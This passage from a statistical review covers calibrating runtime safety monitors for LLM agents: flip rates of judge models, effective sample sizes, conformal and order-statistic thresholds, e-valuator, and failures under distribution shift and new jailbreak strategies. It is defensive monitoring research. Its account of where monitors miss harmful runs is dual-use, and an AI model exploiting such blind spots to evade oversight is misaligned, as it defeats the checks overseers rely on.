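| | Every call disagrees 5% of the time | One call in ten disagrees half the time, the others never |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement | 5% | 5% |
| Flip rate | 9.5% | 5% |
| Waver fraction | 40% | 10% |
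| Conditional flip rate | 24% | 50% |

The last two measures depend on the number of runs, since more runs give each case more chances to waver. If a wavering case is equally likely to have any number of alarms from 1 to *R* − 1, the expected conditional flip rate is (*R* + 1)/(3(*R* − 1)), which is 50% with 5 runs, 41% with 10 and 37% with 20. Both measures are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

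A few repeats per case are enough to estimate the average flip rate. When Weng and colleagues went from three runs per case to six, their estimates changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Estimating the rate for an individual case takes many more. If a case shows no disagreement in 10 re-runs, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 100 re-runs, the limit is 3%.

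Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models the same 90 safety prompts, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs. For GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8, so a higher temperature does not always increase failures. This is a good reason to run the study at the temperature the deployed model will use.

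### Separating the model's variation from the monitor's

Re-judging saved outputs isolates the monitor's own variation, and comparing the result with the overall flip rate shows how much the monitored model adds. For a given case, let *q* be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm on a particular saved output, and let *q̄* be the average of *q* over the outputs the model might produce. Then

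$$2\bar q(1-\bar q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The left side is the flip rate when both the model and the monitor run again. The first term on the right is the flip rate when the monitor re-judges the same output, and the second is the amount the model's variation adds. For example, if a study found an overall flip rate of 9.5% and a re-judging rate of 3%, the model's variation would add the other 6.5 percentage points. A high re-judging rate is a reason to change the monitor, perhaps by having ordinary code do more of the comparison.

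Researchers who did not plan for re-judging can still partly measure the judge's inconsistency by using outputs that happen to be identical. *The Instability of Safety* compared five responses to each prompt at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Among the prompts with identical responses, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

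*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail causes, reports ten such comparisons of 100 prompts each. Between 0 and 28 verdicts changed per comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned identical text for all 100 prompts in both attack conditions, so the 3 to 7 changes there came from the judge alone. GPT-4o mini never repeated a response exactly, so the judge's effect can't be isolated this way for that model.

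Most changes in wording do not affect the verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs with greedy decoding, but only 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the averages. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found the same pattern when they asked 11 older models which of two responses was safer. Up to 5.7% of a judge's votes changed on a re-run, but the share of comparisons each model won moved by no more than 0.6 points. Stable averages are good enough for ranking models, but they are little evidence that a runtime monitor is reliable, because it acts on each verdict separately.

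### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari's study is the most detailed on judges, although it measured preference judging, not safety classification. Four judges compared each pair of fixed answers ten times, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. All four ran at temperature zero, and the reported model version did not change during the tests. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% on 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Its verdict varied on 12.5% of them, and the flip rate among those (the conditional flip rate) was 39.6%. Results on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, were nearly the same.

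The judges' flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conditional rate was 34% to 40% for all of them, so they differed mainly in how often they wavered. These results are a poor guide to a safety monitor's flip rate, because choosing between two good answers may produce more close calls than checking an email's recipient.

Weng and colleagues re-ran judges on a task closer to a monitor's work, giving each judge the same policy and the same record of an agent's actions three times at temperature zero. This gave them a baseline for their main experiment, which tested the effect of rewording the policy. The table shows the flip rates from the baseline test, a later repeat, a test on another benchmark (ATBench) and a test with a differently structured policy.

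| Judge | Main test | Later repeat | ATBench | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 7.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which was almost perfectly stable in Ayyagari's tests, had a flip rate of 7.6% under the different policy. The selection of records also changed, so the policy may not be the only cause. Providers can also update a model between tests, which Weng and colleagues give as a possible reason for differences in the later repeat. An operator therefore can't rely on a published flip rate, even for the same judge model, and should repeat the measurement from time to time. A larger model doesn't necessarily help either, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a flip rate of 6.3% in the main test.

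The baseline matters whenever someone tests a change to the monitor. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini changed on average only 1.1 percentage points more of its verdicts than it did when nothing was reworded. For Gemini 3 Flash, the difference was 7.6 points. Without the baseline, GPT-5.4-mini would have appeared to be the most sensitive judge, because it changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after the rewording.

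*Ajar* (2026) tested systems that decide what an agent has permission to do, a task even closer to the email example. One of them, AC4A, enforces a policy that a model generates. Given identical input, pairs of runs disagreed on 7.0% to 8.8% of verdicts. Each run used a newly generated policy, so one bad policy could affect many verdicts in that run.

*The Instability of Safety* has the most relevant data on how much the monitored model's own outputs vary. It used 876 harmful prompts in 20 configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each), and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts received more than one label when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the figure was 27.3% for the same responses and ranged from 18.4% to 27.7% across four models.

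These percentages are waver fractions over 20 runs, so they are not comparable with a 5% flip rate. They also combine runs at different temperatures. At temperature 0, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received more than one label across the five seeds, compared with 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance, and treating those two labels as one reduced the average over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. All four models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

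The instability mostly affected certain kinds of request. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright prompts make up about an eighth of the set, so a different mix of prompts would have given a quite different average.

### Why ten samples can count as two

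Because requests differ in this way, repeated samples of one request give less information about the average than the same number of samples from different requests. In the uneven version of the email example, a call that disagrees once must be one of the few that disagree half the time, so its next re-run has a 50% chance of disagreeing, while a re-run of a different call still has a 5% chance.

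The correlation between two samples from the same request, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests. If *p* is the probability of disagreement for a given request and *p̄* is its average over all requests, then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]} = 1-\frac{\text{flip rate}}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

The second form follows because the flip rate is 2E[*p*(1 − *p*)] and the two variances add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). The operator can therefore calculate ρ from the average disagreement and the flip rate. In the email example, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 is 9.5%. If every call has the same 5% chance, the flip rate is also 9.5% and ρ is 0. If all the disagreement comes from one call in ten, the flip rate is 5% and ρ is 0.47.

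The next step is to find how many independent samples would be as informative. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, derive this for repeated answers from a language model, using a standard result from survey statistics. Take *n* samples from one request, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

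$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The average of *m* independent samples has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{\rho}\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

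If ρ is 0.48, ten samples from one request count as 1.9 independent samples, and thirty count as 2.0. The effective number can't exceed 2.1, however many samples the request produces.

This affects how precisely the operator knows the 5% figure. A study of 100 calls run ten times each produces 1,000 results, but with ρ at 0.47 they carry only as much information as about 190 independent ones. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 different calls run once each. Treating all the results as independent would wrongly give 0.7. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples calls, keeping all the runs of each call together. Broadwater calculates confidence intervals this way, as do Weng and colleagues.

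### One request or the average request

The limit of 1/ρ applies only to questions about the average over all requests. For a single request, *p* is fixed and separate samples drawn from the same input are independent, so ten samples count as ten. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe therefore distinguish the realized hypothesis, which concerns the particular request being sampled, from the population hypothesis, which concerns the average over all requests. The two are equivalent only when ρ is 0.

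In the email example, the realized question is how often re-runs would disagree with this call, which bears on whether to send this email. The population question is how often re-runs disagree across all harmless calls, which determines the false alarm rate. Repeated samples of one call can answer only the realized question. A hundred consistent re-runs of a call to the finance list would not show that the agent is safe with other requests, or rule out a harmful action that the model repeats every time.

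In November 2026 Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured how much honest runs differ on school-level math word problems from GSM8K and much harder competition problems from AIME. They drew 30 answers per problem from Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 1. They found the most common answer among the first ten, then scored each of the other 20 as +1 if it matched that answer and −1 if it did not. A positive average means that the answers matched more than half the time.

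| | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 300 | 150 |
| Correlation ρ (95% interval) | 0.435 (0.208 to 0.619) | 0.480 (0.405 to 0.544) |
| Limit on effective sample size, 1/ρ | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Average score | +0.96 | −0.15 |
| Problems with a positive score | 99% | 33% |

A model can have a high ρ and still answer consistently. On GSM8K, the model gave the same answer every time for 283 of the 300 problems. There was little variation overall, but much of it was between those problems and the other 17, so ρ was still high. Nearly every problem had a positive score, and so did the average, so the distinction between the two hypotheses made almost no practical difference.

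On AIME, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe ran a sequential test on each problem, using an e-process (a running measure of evidence) with a 5% error limit. The test found that the model favoured its chosen answer on 24% of problems, although the average score across all problems was negative. These findings were not necessarily wrong, since all of them came from the 49 of the 150 problems with positive scores. But it would be a mistake to take a positive result on one problem as evidence that the model is consistent on AIME as a whole. They also ran a test that treated each problem as one observation, repeating it on resampled sets of problems, and it never found the model consistent overall.

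Most of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between problems. When the AIME problems were grouped by how often the first ten answers agreed, ρ within each group was only 0.04 to 0.14. The operator of an email monitor might similarly reduce the correlation by analysing different kinds of request separately, such as those with two possible recipients of the same name. The AIME figures don't apply to email monitoring, since they describe one model's consistency on mathematics and not its safety.

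Samples of a single request can also be correlated if they share a randomly sampled part. For example, ten continuations of the same sampled reasoning show what the model does after that reasoning, but a fresh start might go differently. The study did not measure this type of correlation. Broadwater adds that shared server conditions could correlate repeated runs, which would make confidence intervals that assume independence too narrow.

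### Dividing the budget between cases and repeats

For a fixed number of model runs, the most precise estimate of an average comes from running as many different requests as possible once each. But new cases often cost more than new runs, because someone has to collect and label them. If each case costs *c* times as much as a run, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's formula puts the best number of runs per case at about

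$$n^* = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With ρ at 0.48 and a case costing 20 times as much as a run, the formula gives 4.7, so five runs per case would be best. The formula accounts only for the precision of the average. The operator also needs at least two runs for some cases, even when cases are cheap, because the flip rate and ρ can't be measured from one run per case.

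## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

The repeat-run study produces scores for cases already labelled harmless or harmful. The operator can use some of these cases as a calibration set to choose the threshold, provided those cases are not also used to design or train the monitor.

The simplest email monitor offers little choice of threshold, because its score is always 0 or 1. Suppose it instead re-runs each proposed call ten times and counts the disagreements. If each re-run has a 5% chance of disagreeing with a harmless call and a 40% chance of disagreeing with a harmful one, as in the illustrative example, the four lowest thresholds perform as follows.

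| Disagreements needed for an alarm | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1.15% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 38.2% |

An operator who can accept at most 1% false alarms must require four disagreements, and so misses 38% of harmful calls. A real operator doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a limited number of labelled cases.

### Why the 99th percentile overshoots

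Setting the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from a sample of harmless cases, the obvious method, gives an average false alarm rate above the 1% target on new cases, because the threshold is fitted to the sample. With 100 harmless cases, one scores above the threshold. A new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and two of those places are above the threshold, so the average false alarm rate is 2/101, or about 2%. With 1,000 cases the average is 1.1%, but the true rate still has a 58% chance of being above 1%.

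Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with a 5% target on 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them harmless. The naive threshold kept the true rate below 5% in only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better.

Converting the scores into accurate probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), applied here to 100,000 agent runs, a verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. Both figures are accurate, so 495 runs in the first group and 500 in the second succeed. A rule that flags every run with a chance of success below 1% would flag 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%. Because the probabilities are accurate,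 99.5% of the flagged runs fail, but that doesn't limit the share of successful runs that the rule flags.

### Testing every step of a run

The overshoot is worse when a monitor applies a threshold chosen for single steps to every step of a run, because false alarms build up as they did in the 18-call example. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if false alarms at different steps aren't independent, a false-alarm rate of *p* per step can produce any rate from *p* to *np* over *n* steps. An operator who knows only the rate per step therefore can't work out the rate per run.

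The remedy is to score each run by the highest score it reaches at any step. The monitor raises an alarm during a run exactly when this highest score is above the threshold, so controlling false alarms for the highest score controls them for the whole run, regardless of its length or how closely its steps are related. The procedures below all use the highest score.

### A guarantee on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct the average overshoot by adding a small penalty. For a target *α* and *n* calibration cases, a threshold *λ* is acceptable if

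$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here *R̂*(*λ*) is the average loss on the calibration cases and *B* is the largest loss a case can have. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a harmless run raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. If *m* of the *n* harmless runs score above the threshold, the condition becomes (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*. Adding 1 to *m* counts the next run as a false alarm too. The operator chooses the lowest threshold that meets the condition, since this gives the fewest misses.

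The calibration runs and the next run must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The loss must also change in only one direction as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition, because raising the threshold can only remove them. A loss that combines false alarms and misses does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true loss can then exceed the target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, but the extension needs independent data and a larger sample to compare more candidate thresholds.

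The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

### A guarantee for most calibration sets

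An operator who will use one threshold for months may want more assurance about that particular threshold. One way is to calculate an upper confidence bound on its true false alarm rate. If *m* of *n* harmless runs are above the threshold, the exact bound with confidence 1 − *δ* is

$$U(m)=\max\left\{p:\ \sum_{j=0}^{m}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}\ \ge\ \delta\right\}$$

*U* is the highest true rate at which the probability of *m* or fewer alarms is still at least *δ*. The operator chooses the lowest threshold for which *U* is at most *α*.

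Tong, Feng and Li's method is the order-statistic rule, which works directly from the ranking. It sorts the highest scores of the *n* harmless runs from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as the threshold. The probability that the true false alarm rate exceeds *α* is then at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The rule chooses the smallest *k* for which this sum is at most *δ*. For a simple count of false alarms, it gives the same threshold as the exact confidence bound.

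Suppose the operator has 500 harmless runs, a 1% target and a *δ* of 5%. Two runs above the threshold give an upper bound of 1.25%, which exceeds the target, while one gives 0.95%. The table shows how many runs each method allows above the threshold, assuming no tied scores.

| Method | Runs allowed above the threshold | Average true false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
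| 99th percentile | 5 | 1.20% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 1.00% | 44% |
| Exact confidence bound or order-statistic rule | 1 | 0.40% | 4% |

The stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold, which causes more misses. Gao notes that it also requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution as future runs.

The threshold also depends on the choice of bound. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest option, adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. With 500 runs it adds 5.5 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 1% target. Meeting that target would take about 15,000 runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the tighter Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which would allow none of the 500 runs above the threshold, while the exact bound would allow one.

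### The smallest usable calibration set

Each method has a minimum number of harmless runs below which it can't set a threshold at all. For conformal risk control, the left side of the condition is 1/(*n* + 1) even when no calibration run is above the threshold, so *n* must be at least 1/*α* − 1. For the order-statistic rule, the safest choice is the highest harmless score. The true rate still exceeds *α* with probability (1 − *α*)ⁿ, which must be no more than *δ*. Taking logarithms gives

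$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains, if the highest score can't meet the requirement, no lower one can.

| Target false alarm rate | Conformal risk control | Order-statistic rule, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With fewer cases, the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in Gao's test on web agents, which had only 23 harmless calibration cases. The false alarm rate of zero was therefore meaningless, and Gao reported that the monitor had abstained.

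These minimums are enough to set a threshold, but it may not be a useful one. With 299 harmless runs and a 1% target, the highest score sets the threshold, so one odd run can make the monitor miss most harmful cases. The order-statistic rule's average false alarm rate is then only 0.3%. It rises to 0.5% with 1,000 runs and about 0.8% with 10,000, so a larger calibration set brings the rate closer to the target and lets the monitor catch more harm. The runs must also come from separate requests, because re-running 30 emails ten times would not provide 300 independent cases.

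### Scores with few distinct values

Many monitors have to run below their allowed false-alarm rate because their scores are too coarse. In the email example, requiring three disagreements gives a false-alarm rate of 1.15%, just over a 1% target. The next stricter threshold gives 0.10%, and no calibration method can find one in between.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in language models' estimates of the probability that an email was phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values, and a threshold chosen on a validation set to give 1% false alarms gave 4.0% on the test emails. Two standard ways of correcting probabilities, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, changed nothing because they can't separate emails that have the same score. A conformal threshold based on 2,000 legitimate emails reduced the false alarm rate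 to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails detected fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o used only 10 values, and its conformal threshold detected just 56.4% of bad emails, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Random variation can help here. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a non-zero temperature and compared a single score with the average of three. Averaging increased the number of distinct values from 33 to 105 and raised detection from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms at about 0.5% in both cases. The operator would have to average the calibration scores the same way as the live ones. The operator could instead break ties at random, which would use up the rest of the allowance, but the same email could then get a different verdict each time.

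In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of warnings that an agent is about to fail, 25 of 48 test runs of the monitor raised no alarms with a target false alarm rate of 10%. Too many successful agent runs had reached the highest possible score, so the threshold had to be above it. In an early version of the analysis, which compared scores in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removed the small gap between the threshold and a group of tied scores just below it. This raised the false alarm rate for several test runs.

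### E-valuator's density-ratio score

The methods so far use the existing score. Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator builds a new one from the sequence of scores that a verifier, such as a judge model, gives to an agent's steps. The new score is a density ratio: the likelihood of the sequence in a harmful run divided by its likelihood in a harmless one. In the email example, the ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8, for one disagreement and 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, for one agreement.

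Real score sequences are harder, because scores at different steps depend on one another and no one knows their distributions. E-valuator uses Bayes' rule to turn the problem into one of classification. For the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₜ seen by step *t*,

$$M_t=\frac{p(s_1,\ldots,s_t\mid\text{harmful})}{p(s_1,\ldots,s_t\mid\text{harmless})}=\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_t)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_t)}\times\frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})}$$

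The method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled runs into two halves.
2. On one half, train a separate classifier for each step to predict the run's label from the scores so far. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression.
3. Convert each prediction into odds and multiply by the ratio of harmless to harmful runs in the data. If 20% of the runs are harmful and the classifier gives a 60% chance of harm, *M*ₜ is 1.5 × 4, or 6.
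4. On the other half, record the highest *M*ₜ in each harmless run and apply the order-statistic rule.

If the ratios were exact, *M*ₜ would be an e-process, and Ville's inequality would guarantee a false alarm rate of at most *α* with a threshold of 1/*α* and no calibration. The exact ratio also has the fastest-growing average logarithm of any e-process in harmful runs. Estimated ratios don't guarantee this false alarm rate, so the last step is necessary. That step remains valid even with poor classifiers, provided the harmless runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones, but poor classifiers reduce the power.

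Sadhuka and colleagues also add the roughly 5% chance of a bad calibration set to the false alarm rate. To keep the total at *α*, they use 0.9*α* as the target in the order-statistic rule and 0.1*α* as *δ*. For a total of 1%, this requires at least 765 harmless runs in the half that sets the threshold.

E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks, where a false alarm meant flagging a run that would have succeeded. The table shows the results with a 40% target on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

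| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Order-statistic threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two methods differ greatly in power partly because their false alarm rates differ. The simple threshold raised less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed, perhaps because the verifier wrote its probabilities as text and many were tied. Combining the scores from several steps gives e-valuator more distinct values.

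### How a simple threshold compares with e-valuator

Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors using the same signals and calibration data. Two set a single threshold on the raw signal, one by conformal risk control and the other by an upper confidence bound. The remaining two used e-valuator, one with the 1/*α* threshold and the other with the order-statistic threshold.

The first test used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The signal came from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. Three of the four monitors kept false alarms within their targets. The fourth, e-valuator with the 1/*α* threshold, exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions, which is the risk of treating an estimated ratio as exact. It had the highest power at low targets, but only by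 exceeding them. The order-statistic version and the confidence bound had similar power, and conformal risk control had more power than the confidence bound.

When the simple thresholds caught an incorrect solution, they did so about halfway through on average, while both versions of e-valuator took much longer. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH. With a 30% target, e-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, and the alternatives needed at least 6.8. The two teams used different agents and reward models. Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay only on the runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra difficult cases near the end looks slower.

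The other two tests used harmful text. FineHarm contains single responses, and its signal came from a small classifier trained on the same data set to detect harm token by token. The Anthropic Red Teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and its signal came from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. All four monitors kept false alarms within their targets in both tests.

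| | FineHarm | Red Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Close to 100% | Below 80% |
| Most powerful monitors | Both simple thresholds | E-valuator with the order-statistic threshold |
| Earliest detection | Both simple thresholds | Both simple thresholds |

The choice of signal mattered more than the choice between e-valuator and a single threshold. In a further test on Mistral's MATH solutions, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the reward model with the probability that Mistral gave to its least likely token in each step. This signal needs almost no extra computation, but with a false alarm target near 30%, power fell from over 90% to about 50%, and e-valuator did not recover the lost power. A single threshold is therefore a sensible starting point, and effort is probably better spent on improving the signal. E-valuator may be worth adding when scores mean different things at different steps,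 since a fixed threshold does not adjust for this. The false alarm targets in this test ranged from 5% to 50%, so the results give little indication of performance at 1%.

A monitor that ranks runs well overall can still miss too many harmful cases to be useful at a low false alarm rate. Gao tested monitors that read a model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction in AgentDojo. One had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful run.

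### Combining several scores

An operator may have several scores for the same case, such as semantic entropy and a measure of textual similarity. Raising an alarm whenever any score passes its threshold increases the false alarm rate. If four independent scores each have a 10% false alarm rate, 34% of harmless cases would trigger an alarm.

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, put the scores on a common scale and then apply a stricter joint rule. They convert each score into a conformal p-value, which shows how unusual it would be for a harmless case:

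$$q=\frac{1+\text{number of harmless calibration scores at least as high}}{1+n}$$

They then sort the *K* p-values from lowest to highest and raise an alarm if, for any *j*, the *j*-th is no more than

$$\frac{j}{K}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{(1+\varepsilon)\,(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1K)}$$

The sum of fractions allows for dependence between the scores, which is likely when they all come from the same samples. The factor 1 + *ε* allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a 10% target and *ε* close to zero, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. P-values of 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.5% and 20% would raise an alarm because the third is below 3.6%, even though no score is extreme enough to raise one by itself. With a 1% target, the first limit is 0.12%, and a single score can reach it only if the calibration set has at least 833 harmless cases.

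Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined scores based on 20 answers to each question. The table shows the power at a 10% false alarm rate on two question sets, CoQA and TriviaQA.

| Questions and model | Combined | Best single score | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 71.0% | 71.3% | 56.7% |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 57.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.1% | 68.3% | 50.5% |
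| CoQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 68.3% | 72.8% | 54.5% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 86.5% | 85.4% | 29.6% |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 81.7% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0% | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.9% | 90.4% | 45.2% |

Combining scores rarely does much better than using the best single score, but the best score changes from case to case. Lexical similarity, which measures shared wording, was the best score on CoQA for two models and the worst on TriviaQA for all four. Combining scores therefore reduces the risk of relying on a poor one when an operator doesn't know in advance which will work.

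These figures don't test the guarantee. The calibration set of 1,000 questions was too small for the theory to apply fully, so Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adjusted the constant in the formula until the false alarm rate was 10%. They also counted a question as harmless only if at least 18 of the 20 answers were acceptable. This puts many questions with inconsistent answers in the group not counted as harmless, which makes the task easier for scores that measure inconsistency.

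### When future cases differ from the calibration set

These guarantees all assume that future harmless cases resemble the calibration cases, and that the operator fixed the score before calibration. If the total variation distance between the distributions of future and calibration cases is *ε*, meaning that no event differs in probability by more than *ε*, then Bista and colleagues' bound on the false alarm rate becomes *α* + *ε*. A distance of 3% could therefore raise the false alarm rate from a 1% target to 4%, and the relative increase is largest when the target is low.

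In Gao's AgentDojo test, the calibration and test cases came from different user tasks. With a 10% target and 100 harmless calibration cases, the order-statistic rule set a threshold with an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. On the test tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the two groups had matched, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so bad luck in choosing the calibration set is an unlikely explanation.

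The guarantee can also fail when the attacks change. *Conf-Guard* (2026) calibrated a detector of multi-message jailbreaks on 10 attack strategies and tested it on three others. Its guarantee usually held but sometimes failed, depending on the underlying classifier.

Calibration can fail even when the input stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied systems in which several language models see one another's answers. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, which was 90% in this study. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, the rate fell to 74%. An operator who calibrates an email agent while it works alone and later lets it consult other agents could have the same problem.

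If the operator knows how the mix of cases differs, weighting can correct for it. Each calibration case gets a weight *w* equal to its frequency in live traffic divided by its frequency in the calibration set. For a new case *x*, the condition for conformal risk control becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iL_i(\lambda)+w(x)B}{\sum_i w_i+w(x)}\le\alpha$$

In the earlier example, where ambiguous cases made up half of the study but 10% of the traffic, ambiguous cases would get a weight of 0.2 and clear cases a weight of 1.8. These weights correct the proportions but can't account for a type of request that is missing from the calibration set.

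An unknown shift is harder to correct, but it can sometimes be detected without labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved security classifiers to a different data set, and at least 96% of their prediction sets were empty, meaning no label was consistent with the calibration data. For the email monitor, the equivalent warning would be a sudden rise in the share of calls that raise an alarm, although a wave of real attacks could also cause this. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting and scoring a new set of legitimate cases after any update to the scorer.

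Even without a shift, the guarantee covers the false-alarm rate averaged over all harmless cases, not the rate for each kind of case. In Gao's AgentDojo test with a 5% target, a monitor that used only the visible text raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases. Both were among the 14 or so Slack cases, a rate of about 14%, although the numbers are small.

Calibration labels can also be wrong. If some harmful cases end up in the harmless set, their high scores push the threshold up, which reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more harmful cases. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by using information about how often labels are wrong to choose a lower-ranked score as the threshold.

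### Controlling misses instead

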